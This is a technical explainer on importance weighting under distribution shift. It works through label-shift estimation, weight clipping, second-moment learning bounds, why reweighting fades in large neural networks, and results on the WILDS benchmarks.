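For groups A and B, this objective is $\tfrac12(0.9g_A^2+0.1g_B^2)-0.5g_A-0.5g_B$, which is smallest at $g_A=0.556$ and $g_B=5$. Another method, kernel mean matching, chooses weights so that the weighted training inputs have the same average features as the target inputs, with an upper limit on each weight.

All of these methods estimate the weights before training the model, so any error in the weights carries over into training. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* that this two-step approach often does poorly with complex data and deep models. Their method instead updates the weights in every batch, using the model's current features or losses. It also needs a small labelled sample from the target, which lets it estimate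 the full ratio $w(x,y)$ rather than just the ratio for inputs.

### Class weights from a confusion matrix

Under label shift, the developer needs only one weight per class, $w_j=p_{\text{target}}(y=j)/p_{\text{train}}(y=j)$. Kimura and Hino describe a 2018 method by Lipton and colleagues that estimates these weights from unlabelled target data and the predictions of any reasonably accurate classifier. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of training-side examples, held back from training, that belong to class $j$ and that the classifier assigns to class $i$. Let $b_i$ be the share of target examples that it assigns to class $i$. If inputs within each class have not changed, the classifier confuses the classes at the same rates as before, so

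$$b_i=\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad Cw=b$$

Suppose A and B are now the classes to predict, and that the classifier is right on 90 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B. On a half-and-half target it predicts A for $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.4=65$ per cent of examples. The equations are

$$0.81\,w_A+0.04\,w_B=0.65, \qquad 0.09\,w_A+0.06\,w_B=0.35$$

and their solution is $w_A=0.556$ and $w_B=5$. Simply counting the predictions would have put B at 35 per cent of the target and given it a weight of 3.5.

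The method magnifies errors. If the classifier had predicted B for 40 per cent of the target sample instead of 35, the estimated weight would have been 6, which corresponds to a B share of 60 per cent. An error of 5 points in the predictions would become an error of 10 points in the class share. A weaker classifier magnifies errors more, and if it predicts B equally often for both classes, the equations have no unique solution. The error bound that Kimura and Hino quote reflects this, since the squared error of the weights is at most proportional to $1/\lambda_{\min}^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C$.

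The equations can still be solved when the shift is not label shift, but the weights they give can be wrong. Suppose B still makes up 10 per cent of the target, but the inputs in class A have changed, and the classifier now mistakes 20 per cent of them for B, up from 10 per cent. It then predicts B for 24 per cent of examples, and the method returns $w_B=2.8$, as if B had grown to 28 per cent. The weights are positive and average to 1, so inspecting them does not reveal the mistake.

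### Trading bias for variance

Practitioners often make the weights less extreme, which adds bias but reduces variance. Clipping replaces every weight above a limit $D$ with $D$. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A relative weight compares the target with a blend of the two distributions:

$$w_\alpha(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{target}}(x)}$$

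The relative weight cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, however rare an input is in training. According to Kimura and Hino, it is also more stable to compute than full or flattened weights, which still require the original ratio.

Here is what each method does to the example, after dividing by the total weight.

| Weights | Group A | Group B | Implied share of B | Estimated loss | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
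| None | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.130 | 1,000 |
| Relative, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.714 | 1.667 | 20.6% | 0.162 | 889 |
| Flattened, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.745 | 2.236 | 25% | 0.175 | 800 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.556 | 2 | 28.6% | 0.186 | 723 |
| Full | 0.556 | 5 | 50% | 0.250 | 360 |

Whether clipping is worthwhile depends on the number of examples. If the target really is half A and half B, clipping at 2 makes the estimate too low by 0.064 on average. With 1,000 examples, this bias is much larger than the full weights' standard error of 0.025. With 50 examples, 45 from A and 5 from B, the full weights have a standard error of 0.112. The clipped estimate has a standard error of 0.070 and the same bias, which gives a typical total error of 0.095, so clipping helps. The clipping limit should therefore rise with the number of examples.

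Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, study kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth functions to data. They prove that when the true weights have no upper limit, clipping them at a limit that rises at a suitable rate with the sample size gives a better guarantee than using them unclipped. For one intermediate combination of smoothness and model capacity, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$ with clipping and, in the worst case they allow, as $n^{-1/4}$ without it. Halving the guaranteed error would then take about 8 times as much data with clipping and 16 times without.

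Clipping can also reduce the error caused by a wrong guess about the target. If the target is 95 per cent A, the clipped estimate is off by 0.071, about half the error of the fully weighted estimate. But clipping helps only when the true target is closer to the training mix than the developer expected. If the target were 80 per cent B, the true loss would be 0.34, and clipping would increase the error from 0.09 to 0.154.

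### The second-moment bound

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) shows that when the weights are known exactly, precision depends on them mainly through their second moment, $d_2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]$. Correct weights average 1, so their variance is $d_2-1$. In the example, $d_2=0.9\times0.556^2+0.1\times5^2=2.78$, and the effective sample size is $n/d_2=1000/2.78=360$.

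For a model fixed in advance, a loss between 0 and 1, and weights no larger than $M$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$L_{\text{target}}(f)\le\hat L_w(f)+\frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

In the example, the two added terms total 0.139 at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 0.079 for 1,000 examples drawn from the target. If the weights are unbounded but have a finite second moment, a similar bound covers all models in a class at once. Its margin is proportional to $\sqrt{d_2}$ and shrinks as about $n^{-3/8}$, slower than the usual $n^{-1/2}$.

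An upper bound alone does not rule anything out, since the true error may be much smaller. Cortes and colleagues therefore also prove a lower bound. If the weights are bounded and vary enough for the sample size, and the class includes a model that is always wrong, then with some fixed positive probability the weighted loss of at least one model misses its target loss by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_2-1}{4n}}$$

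This means a developer cannot treat $n$ unevenly weighted examples as if they were $n$ ordinary ones. To keep the same guarantee for every model in the class, the number of examples must grow in proportion to $d_2$, even when the developer knows the weights perfectly.

The second moment of the importance weights matters more than the largest weight. The blog post *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. They are almost identical, but the ratio of their densities grows without limit far from the centre. The resulting huge weights do little harm because almost no examples receive them. For two such distributions with means $\mu$ apart, the second moment is $d_2=e^{\mu^2}$, which is 1.0025 here. When the means are 2 apart, $d_2$ is 54.6, so 1,000 examples have an effective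 sample size of about 18. When they are 3 apart, $d_2$ exceeds 8,000.

Differences in spread can be worse. Cortes and colleagues show that for normal distributions the second moment of the weights is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target one. They tested this on a simple two-dimensional classification task using mixtures of normal distributions. Importance weighting converged fairly quickly at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50 per cent after 5,000 training examples. In such cases a few examples far from the centre get very large weights and effectively determine which model is selected in training.

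A developer can compute the effective sample size from the estimated weights before training, and a very low value is a good reason not to use those weights. A high value is less informative. If the training data contained 1,000 examples from A and none from B, all the weights would be equal and the effective sample size would be 1,000, even though half of the target was missing from the data.

### When weights are unnecessary

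Even under covariate shift, the best model may not depend on the weights. Suppose the correct output is 0 for every example in group A and 1 for every example in group B, and training minimises squared error. Group B makes up 10% of the training data and half of the target data. A model that must give the same output for every example learns 0.1 without weights and 0.5 with them, and its average squared error on the target is 0.41 without weights and 0.25 with them. A model that can give each group its own output learns 0 for A and 1 for B, with or without weights.

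The second model is well specified, meaning that it can express the true relation between inputs and outputs. Tian gives the general argument for models with a fixed set of parameters. Gogolashvili and colleagues extend it to kernel ridge regression, which covers both simple models and very flexible ones. Let $f^*$ be the best function in the model class for the target inputs, and $f_v$ the best one for the input distribution that the chosen weights $v$ imply. With suitable regularisation, and with high probability, the fitted function $\hat f$ satisfies a bound of the form

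$$\|\hat f-f^*\|_{\text{target}}\le c\,\sqrt{G}\;n^{-\rho}+\|f_v-f^*\|_{\text{target}}$$

Here $\rho$ is positive, $c$ depends on the weights and the difficulty of the problem, and $G$ measures how far the target inputs differ from those the weights imply. The first term shrinks as the amount of data grows, but the second does not. If the true relation lies in the model class, $f_v$ and $f^*$ are the same function for any valid weights, and the second term is zero. Equal weights are then enough in the long run, and they may be better in practice because they add no variance.

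This result requires the shift to be covariate shift, since a change in $p(y\mid x)$ would leave the model learning the wrong relation. The model class must contain the true relation or approximate it arbitrarily closely, and the function being learned must meet a smoothness condition. Outputs must be bounded, and training inputs must cover the target inputs well enough to keep $G$ finite. In the example with equal weights, $G$ is at most 5, the largest importance weight, so the first term is multiplied by at most about 2.2. The shift still slows learning, but it no longer biases the result.

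Gaussian kernels can approximate a very wide range of functions. Linear models, polynomial models and kernels built from a fixed number of random features cannot, so weights can still matter for them however much data there is. In kernel ridge regression, giving an example a small weight has the same effect as regularising its fit more strongly, so weights can change even a flexible model when data is limited. In large neural networks, weights often have little lasting effect for a separate reason related to how training proceeds.

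Nobody can be sure in advance that a model is well specified, but fitting it both with and without weights gives a rough test. If the weights are correct and the two fits' predictions on target inputs differ by more than sampling noise would explain, the model is probably too simple for the task.

### Weights that go out of date

An importance weight has the target distribution in its numerator, so when the target changes, the correct weight changes. Suppose the target in the example was half A and half B when the developer calculated the weights, but has since moved to 95 per cent A. The correct weights are now 1.056 for A and 0.5 for B. The old weight for B is ten times the correct one, and once A passed 70 per cent of the target, the old estimate became worse than an unweighted one. Updating the weights during training, as Fang and colleagues do, does not solve this unless the developer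 also keeps the target sample up to date.

The target is often unknown because it lies in the future. In that case, Jeong and colleagues weight past data by age, using the trade-off between mismatch and sample size described earlier. The best weights depend on how strongly the random changes persist from one period to the next.

Three familiar rules turn out to be best in different conditions:

- If sampling noise dominates, the developer should pool all the data equally.
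- If the shifts dominate and each period depends directly only on the one before, most of the weight should go to the latest period, in proportion to how strongly the changes persist, with the rest spread evenly over the past.
- If part of each period's random change also carries over separately into the next, the weights should fall off exponentially with age, again with a small equal share for every period.

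Their recommended formula combines all three. With $K$ past periods of equal size, the weight of the period $k$ steps back is

$$\beta_k=\frac{\alpha_1}{K}+\alpha_2\,\mathbf{1}[k=1]+\alpha_3\,\frac{\theta^{k-1}}{\sum_{j=1}^K\theta^{j-1}}, \qquad \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3=1$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=1]$ is 1 for the latest period and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the shares $\alpha$ and the decay rate $\theta$ by cross-validation. For example, with four periods, shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and $\theta=0.5$, the weights from newest to oldest are 0.617, 0.183, 0.117 and 0.083. The four periods then have an effective sample size of about 2.3 periods.

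Jeong and colleagues tested the formula on the Yearbook dataset, where a model predicts gender from American school photographs. The training photographs date from before 1970 and the test photographs from after. They took models trained by 11 methods and fitted a new final layer to each, using age-based weights. Accuracy rose for 10 of the 11, including ERM, which improved from 80.9 to 84.0 per cent. But the comparison models had no refitted final layer, so some of the gain may have come from the refitting rather than the weights.

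They also predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices, updating the model every week. Here they learned the weights by finding which combination of past weeks best matched the average inputs of each following week. The learned weights did better than pooling the data or using only the latest ten weeks, but no better than exponential weights with a tuned half-life. They also looked much like exponential weights. A heuristic like exponential decay can therefore be close to optimal if the data drift randomly and the decay rate is tuned.

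Age-based weights are less suited to a steady trend. If group B's share fell from 50 to 30 to 10 to 5 per cent over the last four periods, the four weights above would produce a training mix with 12.6 per cent B. No weighted average of these periods could go below 5 per cent, even if B's share kept falling. Jeong and colleagues intend their method for the random changes that remain after accounting for trends and seasons.

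### Separating predictable shift from random shift

Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) deal with both kinds of change at once in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*. They assume that the training population first changes systematically, for instance because one hospital treats older patients, and that many small random changes then affect both inputs and outcomes. Reweighting suits the systematic change, but applying it to the random changes makes the weights follow noise in the inputs and leaves the random changes in the outcomes uncorrected.

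They measure the strength of the random changes with a quantity $\delta^2$, which acts like extra sampling variance. For estimating an average in the target, $n$ training examples with only random shift have an effective sample size of

$$\frac{1}{1/n+\delta^2}$$

With $n=1000$ and $\delta^2=0.001$, this is 500. An unlimited number of examples from the same source would be worth only $1/\delta^2=1000$, because they would all share the same random difference from the target. The method estimates $\delta^2$ by comparing only the inputs, assuming that random changes affect inputs and outcomes equally.

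The method identifies systematic changes by finding input variables whose averages differ by more than chance and random shift would explain. If the developer in the example has 200 target inputs, a typical random difference is $\sqrt{1/1000+1/200+0.001}=0.084$ standard deviations. A rise in group B from 10 to 12 per cent would be a difference of 0.067 standard deviations, which is too small to justify new weights. A rise to 50 per cent would be 1.33 standard deviations, about 16 times the typical size, so the developer should reweight by group.

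After reweighting on the inputs that changed systematically, the method combines information from the training and target samples to reduce the remaining noise. It relies more on the target inputs when $\delta^2$ is large and more on the training data when the target sample is small. Jin and Rothenhäusler call their procedures for choosing which inputs to reweight on and for estimating $\delta^2$ heuristic because their proofs do not cover every choice made from the data.

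The approach was tested on estimating an average outcome or treatment effect at one site from another site's data. In a project where 25 laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, the version for purely random shift reduced error by up to 40 per cent for one hypothesis, compared with a standard method that combines weighting with an outcome model. In a second collection, whose organisers deliberately chose sites that differed, the combined method usually had the lowest error, though the version for purely random shift came close.

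Both versions also beat the weighting methods at estimating the share of people with high incomes in different US states. But their 95 per cent intervals still contained the true figure too rarely in several states, including California, New York and Tennessee. This may be because outcomes shifted more than inputs did, which a single $\delta^2$ can't represent. All three tests compared places and estimated averages, so they do not show how well the combined method would work for training a model on data that change over time.

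## Why reweighting often changes little in large neural networks

Correct importance weights can still leave the finished model almost unchanged. If a model has to get some training examples wrong, the weights help determine which ones. A large neural network can often fit every training example, so there is no trade-off between examples. The weights then mainly affect how fast the network learns each part of the data, and their effect fades if training goes on long enough.

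### The cat and dog experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). They trained a convolutional network, a common type of image model, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, with nine random starting points for each. Each run made 1,000 passes through the data.

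Early in training, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs depended strongly on the weighting. By the end, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. On average, 82 per cent of the 17 weightings also gave an individual test image the same label, while networks with the same weighting but different starting points agreed 78 per cent of the time. The 82 per cent figure is somewhat inflated because it uses a majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, which removes some random variation.

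The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton gave 5 per cent of the training images the wrong label, and when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, however, BERT's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Practitioners usually train it for 3 or 4, so they would stop while the weights still mattered.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A deeper network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs. Without batch normalisation, it behaved like the simpler network, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

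*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with 500 epochs, three starting points and weights of up to 128:1. By around epoch 230, the networks classified about half of the test images as dogs, whatever the weighting. When the two classes were the same size, L2 regularisation again preserved some of the effect of weighting and dropout did not. When one class had 4 to 16 times as many training images as the other, the networks favoured the larger class, and weighting did not correct this even with L2 regularisation. This conflict remains unresolved, because each setting had three runs and no explanation was tested.

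Vo also found that weights still helped after 10,000 epochs when a small network was learning to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, one with ten times as many points as the other. The unweighted network was still misclassifying test points from the smaller class, so it may have needed more training. A separate test of covariate shift shows little, because every network scored about 50 per cent on a two-class task, including one trained without any shift.

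### Why the effect fades

The usual explanation starts with a linear classifier and data that a straight boundary can separate. Let $m$ be an example's margin, the classifier's score for the correct class, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when $m$ is large.

Once the classifier gets every training point right, multiplying all its parameters by a number above 1 increases every margin and lowers the loss without moving the boundary. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the parameters. Write them as a length $R$ times a direction $u$, and let $m_i(u)$ be the margin of example $i$ when the length is 1. The weighted loss is then approximately

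$$\sum_i w_i\,e^{-R\,m_i(u)}=\sum_i e^{-R\left(m_i(u)-\frac{\ln w_i}{R}\right)}$$

A weight of $w_i$ has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by $(\ln w_i)/R$. As $R$ grows, this reduction shrinks to zero and the examples with the smallest margins dominate the sum. The direction that minimises the loss therefore approaches the one that maximises the smallest margin. This direction defines the maximum-margin boundary, which is the same for any positive weights.

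Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain this more simply in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and repeating a point does not move the widest gap between the classes.

For example, a training set might have two white points at $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and two black points at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The maximum-margin boundary is the vertical line halfway between the colours. If each white point has 256 times the weight of a black one, the best boundary moves towards the black points by about $\ln(256)/(2R)$, where $R$ is how steeply the score changes with distance. The shift is 0.55 when $R=5$, 0.28 when $R=10$ and 0.06 when $R=50$, and it approaches zero as $R$ grows, which returns the boundary to the middle.

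Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that the limit does not depend on the weights and bound how far the classifier is from it after $t$ steps. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. This fits the slow fading in the experiments. Training does converge faster when the weights favour points near the boundary.

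If no straight line can separate the data, the parameters cannot grow without limit in every direction, and the weights keep a lasting effect. In Vo's experiment with the half-moons, a linear classifier's final boundary depended on the weights. When the two moons were the same size, the weights did not affect the final boundary of a network that could separate them.

The theory is less complete for neural networks. Xu and colleagues show that under very weak regularisation, a network that separates its training data approaches the same maximum margin however the training examples are weighted. The proof requires that scaling the parameters only scales the output, which rules out the bias terms that most networks have. Two networks can also have equal margins but different boundaries. The evidence that real networks end up with similar boundaries therefore comes mainly from experiments.

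### Weights that adapt during training

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that adjusting the weights during training, for instance by raising them for examples the model still gets wrong, often leads to the same result as unweighted training. They study what they call generalised reweighting, in which every example has a weight at each step and the weights may change between steps. This includes fixed importance weights and group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss.

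The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by adding multiples of the training inputs. The weights affect the multiples but cannot move the parameters in any other direction. If the training inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every example.

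Suppose a linear model with three parameters is trained on two inputs, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, with correct outputs 2 and 3. Starting from zero, gradient descent never changes the third parameter, because the third coordinate of both inputs is zero. If it fits both examples, it ends at $(2,3,0)$. Giving the first example a weight of 100 would make the first parameter reach 2 sooner, but the final parameters would be the same.

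To guarantee convergence, Zhai and colleagues assume that each weight settles at a positive value and that the learning rate is small. They extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss. As the width grows, the difference between the final predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM-trained network shrinks to zero. For logistic loss without regularisation, they prove the result only for linear models.

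These assumptions exclude many practical networks. The proof for wide networks needs a smooth activation function, which rules out the widely used ReLU. It also relies on very wide networks behaving almost like linear models during training, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently. Their demonstration used a linear model and six images of handwritten digits. Still, a later thesis, *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), counts reweighting among the heuristic methods that usually do not work as expected under distribution shift.

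### How to keep the weights' effect

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all three distinctions by step 70. These figures are for the training data.

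In a simplified mathematical model, when common classes have 10 times as many examples as rare ones, the network learns to tell the common classes apart about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as fast as it learns to tell the rare ones apart. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size make the speeds equal. Training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights, so the weights help only if training stops before then.

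Strong L2 regularisation works by limiting how large the parameters can grow. In the four-point example, a penalty that kept $R$ at 5 would leave the boundary 0.55 from the middle, however long training lasted. A weaker penalty that let $R$ reach 10 would leave it at 0.28. The same weights would then produce different corrections, and we can't tell from the importance ratio which penalty is right. Byrd and Lipton raise this objection, which also applies to the choice of stopping time. Zhai and colleagues add that in their setting the penalty must noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, or the model will still end up close to the ERM solution.

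Wang and colleagues instead change the loss. For large margins, they replace $e^{-m}$ with $1/m^\alpha$, which falls much more slowly. The weighted loss becomes

$$\sum_i\frac{w_i}{(R\,m_i(u))^\alpha}=\frac{1}{R^\alpha}\sum_i\frac{w_i}{m_i(u)^\alpha}$$

The length $R$ is now only a common factor, so the best direction depends on the weights however large $R$ becomes. In the four-point example with $\alpha=1$, the best vertical boundary is 0.88 from the middle for any large $R$. This may be too far, because the ordinary importance ratio is not necessarily the best weight, even when the loss responds to weights. In one mathematical model with balanced test data, Wang and colleagues prove that weights close to the cube of the class ratio give good results. For a 10:1 imbalance, these weights are about 1,000. In the same model, the maximum-margin classifier has an error rate of at least one in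 eight if the imbalance is severe enough.

They tested these ideas on cat and dog images with a 10:1 imbalance, and on a small sample of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In the CelebA sample, hair colour and gender define four groups of very unequal size. Both test sets were balanced. "Stronger weights" in the table are the usual weights raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA.

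| Loss and weights | When training stopped | Accuracy, cats and dogs | Accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no weights | After a perfect fit | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary, usual weights | After a perfect fit | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Ordinary, usual weights | Early | 62.5% | 84.9% |
| Ordinary, subsampled data | After a perfect fit | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| Polynomial, usual weights | After a perfect fit | 60.4% | 80.7% |
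| Polynomial, stronger weights | After a perfect fit | 63.0% | 82.7% |
| Polynomial, stronger weights | Early | 63.5% | 85.9% |

When the network fit the training data perfectly under the ordinary loss, weighting did no better than not weighting. Switching to the polynomial loss made weighting help, but weighted training with the ordinary loss, stopped early, did about as well on cats and dogs and better on CelebA. The researchers report no unweighted run that stopped early, so some of that gain may come from stopping early rather than from the weights. Tuning the polynomial loss and the exponent on the weights raised accuracy on cats and dogs to 67.3 per cent. Another loss, which shifts and rescales the network's outputs for each class, reached 69.3 per cent after similar tuning.

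Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until the groups are balanced. Permanently discarding an example gives it a weight of zero, so the theorems about positive weights do not apply. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling to change the class balance did alter their networks' predictions, and they suggest it as an alternative to weighting when data are plentiful. On CelebA, subsampling raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 43.1 to 72.1 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for the tuned polynomial loss. But balancing the groups cut the training set from 3,255 images to 132, and the 72.1 per cent figure had a standard error of 8.6 points.

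If the model cannot fit all its training data, discarding examples may be worse than weighting them. This often happens when practitioners keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer on new data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study this case for two normally distributed classes and squared loss. Let $\pi$ be the smaller class's share of the data and $\delta$ the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples. If $\delta<2\pi$, the weight that makes the error rates of the two classes equal is

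$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

The first term is the usual class ratio. When $\pi$ and $\delta$ are both 0.2, this ratio is 4, but the required weight is 7. If each class mean is two standard deviations from the midpoint between the means, the formulas give an error of about 5.5 per cent for both classes with this weight and 9.1 per cent after subsampling. When $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi$, no finite weight makes the error rates equal.

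Weighting can also help when a model is too simple for its task. Amoukou and colleagues trained boosted decision trees to correct an existing model under shifts that changed both inputs and labels. Their weights improved performance by 6 to 18 per cent on average, depending on the size of the shift, compared with 4 to 17 per cent for equal weights. With a linear model that could not express the true relation, weighting improved results substantially under harmful shifts, while equal weights gave little or no gain. Labelled target data improved the trees' performance by 37 to 50 per cent, far more than any weights did.

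### Why mixture weights still matter in pretraining

The argument that reweighting changes little applies to models that fit their training data perfectly, usually after many passes. In language-model pretraining, however, developers usually train on most of the text only once or a few times, and the model cannot predict every next word with certainty because the same opening words can continue in many ways. The loss therefore never approaches zero, and the model still has to trade accuracy on some text for accuracy on other text.

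Mixture weights also determine which data the model sees. With a fixed training budget and enough unused code, raising code's share from 10 to 30 per cent gives the model three times as much code to learn from, not just a larger weight on the same examples. This helps explain why, in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, optimised mixtures clearly beat equal shares on CommonCrawl text.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset for many epochs comes closer to the conditions in which the effect of reweighting fades. So does repeating a small data source many times during pretraining, though the experiments above did not test that case.

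### Checking whether weights have an effect

A practitioner can test whether the effect of the weights fades over time by training one model with weights and one without, from the same starting point, and comparing them at several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they can record the training loss, the share of predictions in each class and the error of each group on labelled data that resemble the target. Repeating both runs from a few other starting points shows how much of the difference is random.

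If the two models differ early on but become alike as the training loss approaches zero, the weights mainly affect the speed of learning. The practitioner can then weight the validation data to match the target and keep the checkpoint with the best score, or try stronger regularisation or subsampling. If the difference persists, the weights are still affecting the model, and the practitioner can check whether they are helping by measuring each group's error on the target-like data. Comparing only the final checkpoints could miss an earlier one at which the weighted model did better on the target.

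## Testing on benchmarks of distribution shift

A developer has to test weighted and unweighted models on data from another distribution to find out whether the weights help under shift. Several public benchmarks supply such data. On most of them, methods that reweight the training data have done no better than ERM. The clearest exceptions involve subpopulation shifts in which the score depends on a group that was scarce in training.

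### What a sound test needs

A robustness test needs labelled target data that nobody has used for training or tuning. It also needs a test set from the training distribution, which shows how well the model does without a shift. Papers often attribute the difference between the two scores to the shift, but the target data may simply be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that detects wheat heads in photographs of fields. Heads are harder to detect where wheat grows densely, so the model could do worse in a densely planted region even if it had been trained on images from that region.

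Developers can separate the two causes by keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. An ideal oracle model would be trained on as many examples as the ordinary model, all from the target distribution, but few developers have that many target labels. Koh and colleagues often train a mixed model instead, putting some target data into the training set and testing on the rest. If the mixed model does much better on the target data than the ordinary model, the shift caused at least part of the drop in performance.

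The choice of comparison can considerably change the estimated effect of a shift. In RxRx1, a dataset of microscope images of cells, an ERM model scored 35.9 per cent on new images from the laboratory batches it had trained on and 29.9 per cent on other batches, which suggests that the shift lowered accuracy by 6 points. A model trained partly on the other batches scored 39.8 per cent on them, which puts the drop at about 10 points. The first comparison underestimated the drop mainly because the images from the training batches included more of a rare cell type on which the models were less accurate.

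Performance gaps are sometimes unrelated to distribution shift. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training only on the groups with the worst results did not improve performance on them. Performance was worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, even though they made up more than 90 per cent of the stops. The data for these groups seem to be noisier, so giving them more weight would not have helped.

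The test also needs a rule for choosing hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the strength of the weights, without looking at the test data. The *submission guidelines* for MillionTrees, a benchmark on finding trees in aerial images, forbid using the test set for training or model selection and require results from at least three random seeds. Koh and colleagues choose hyperparameters on a validation set from domains that appear in neither the training set nor the test set.

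### WILDS and its measured gaps

Koh and colleagues released WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts, in 2020, and later work still uses it as a baseline. Most of its datasets test models on domains absent from training. One of them, iWildCam, contains 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, and a model must identify the species in each photograph or label it empty. The researchers randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. They score models by macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over species so that rare species count as much as common ones.

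Camelyon17 contains about 456,000 small images cut from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to detect tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth because its images looked the most different, largely due to how hospitals stain their slides.

The table gives their results for ERM and group DRO. Higher scores are better.

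| Dataset and task | What shifts | Reference score | ERM under shift | Group DRO under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species | Camera | 47.0 (training cameras) | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, tumour tissue | Hospital | 93.2 (training hospitals) | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batch | 39.8 (mixed) | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, properties of molecules | Molecular structure | 34.4 (random split) | 27.2 | 22.4 |
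| GlobalWheat, wheat heads | Country | 63.3 (mixed) | 49.6 | 47.9 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 (worst group) | 70.0 |
| FMoW, land use | Year and region | 48.6 (mixed) | 32.3 (worst region) | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap, household wealth | Country, urban or rural | 0.60 (mixed) | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon, star ratings | Reviewer | 71.9 (average) | 53.8 (10th percentile) | 53.3 |
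| Py150, code completion | Code repository | 75.4 (training repositories) | 67.9 | 65.9 |

On GlobalWheat, the mixed comparison required a slightly different test set. On the one that group DRO faced, ERM scored 51.2.

Koh and colleagues selected datasets in which shift hurt performance, so these gaps cannot be used to estimate how often shift is harmful. They left out several other datasets, including some based on Amazon and Yelp reviews, because performance fell only modestly.

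### How weights did on WILDS

Group DRO beat ERM only on CivilComments, where the score is the lowest accuracy on toxic or harmless comments across eight demographic groups. All of these groups also appear in training, some rarely. Koh and colleagues also tested CORAL, which penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features, and IRM, which penalises features for which different domains would need different classifiers. CORAL scored 65.6 and IRM 66.3, against 56.0 for ERM, but the researchers attribute both gains to their code, which oversampled the scarce groups. All three improvements therefore involved giving scarce groups more weight, and all three models still scored at least 22 points below ERM's average accuracy.

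When the test domains are new, weighting the training domains can help only if some of them resemble the test domains more than others do. Group DRO has no information about that resemblance. It gives more weight to whichever training hospital has the highest loss, and that hospital may not resemble the test hospital.

Training losses gave group DRO little indication of which region to upweight in FMoW, even though the same world regions appear in training and test. The differences in accuracy between regions appeared only in images from later years than the training data.

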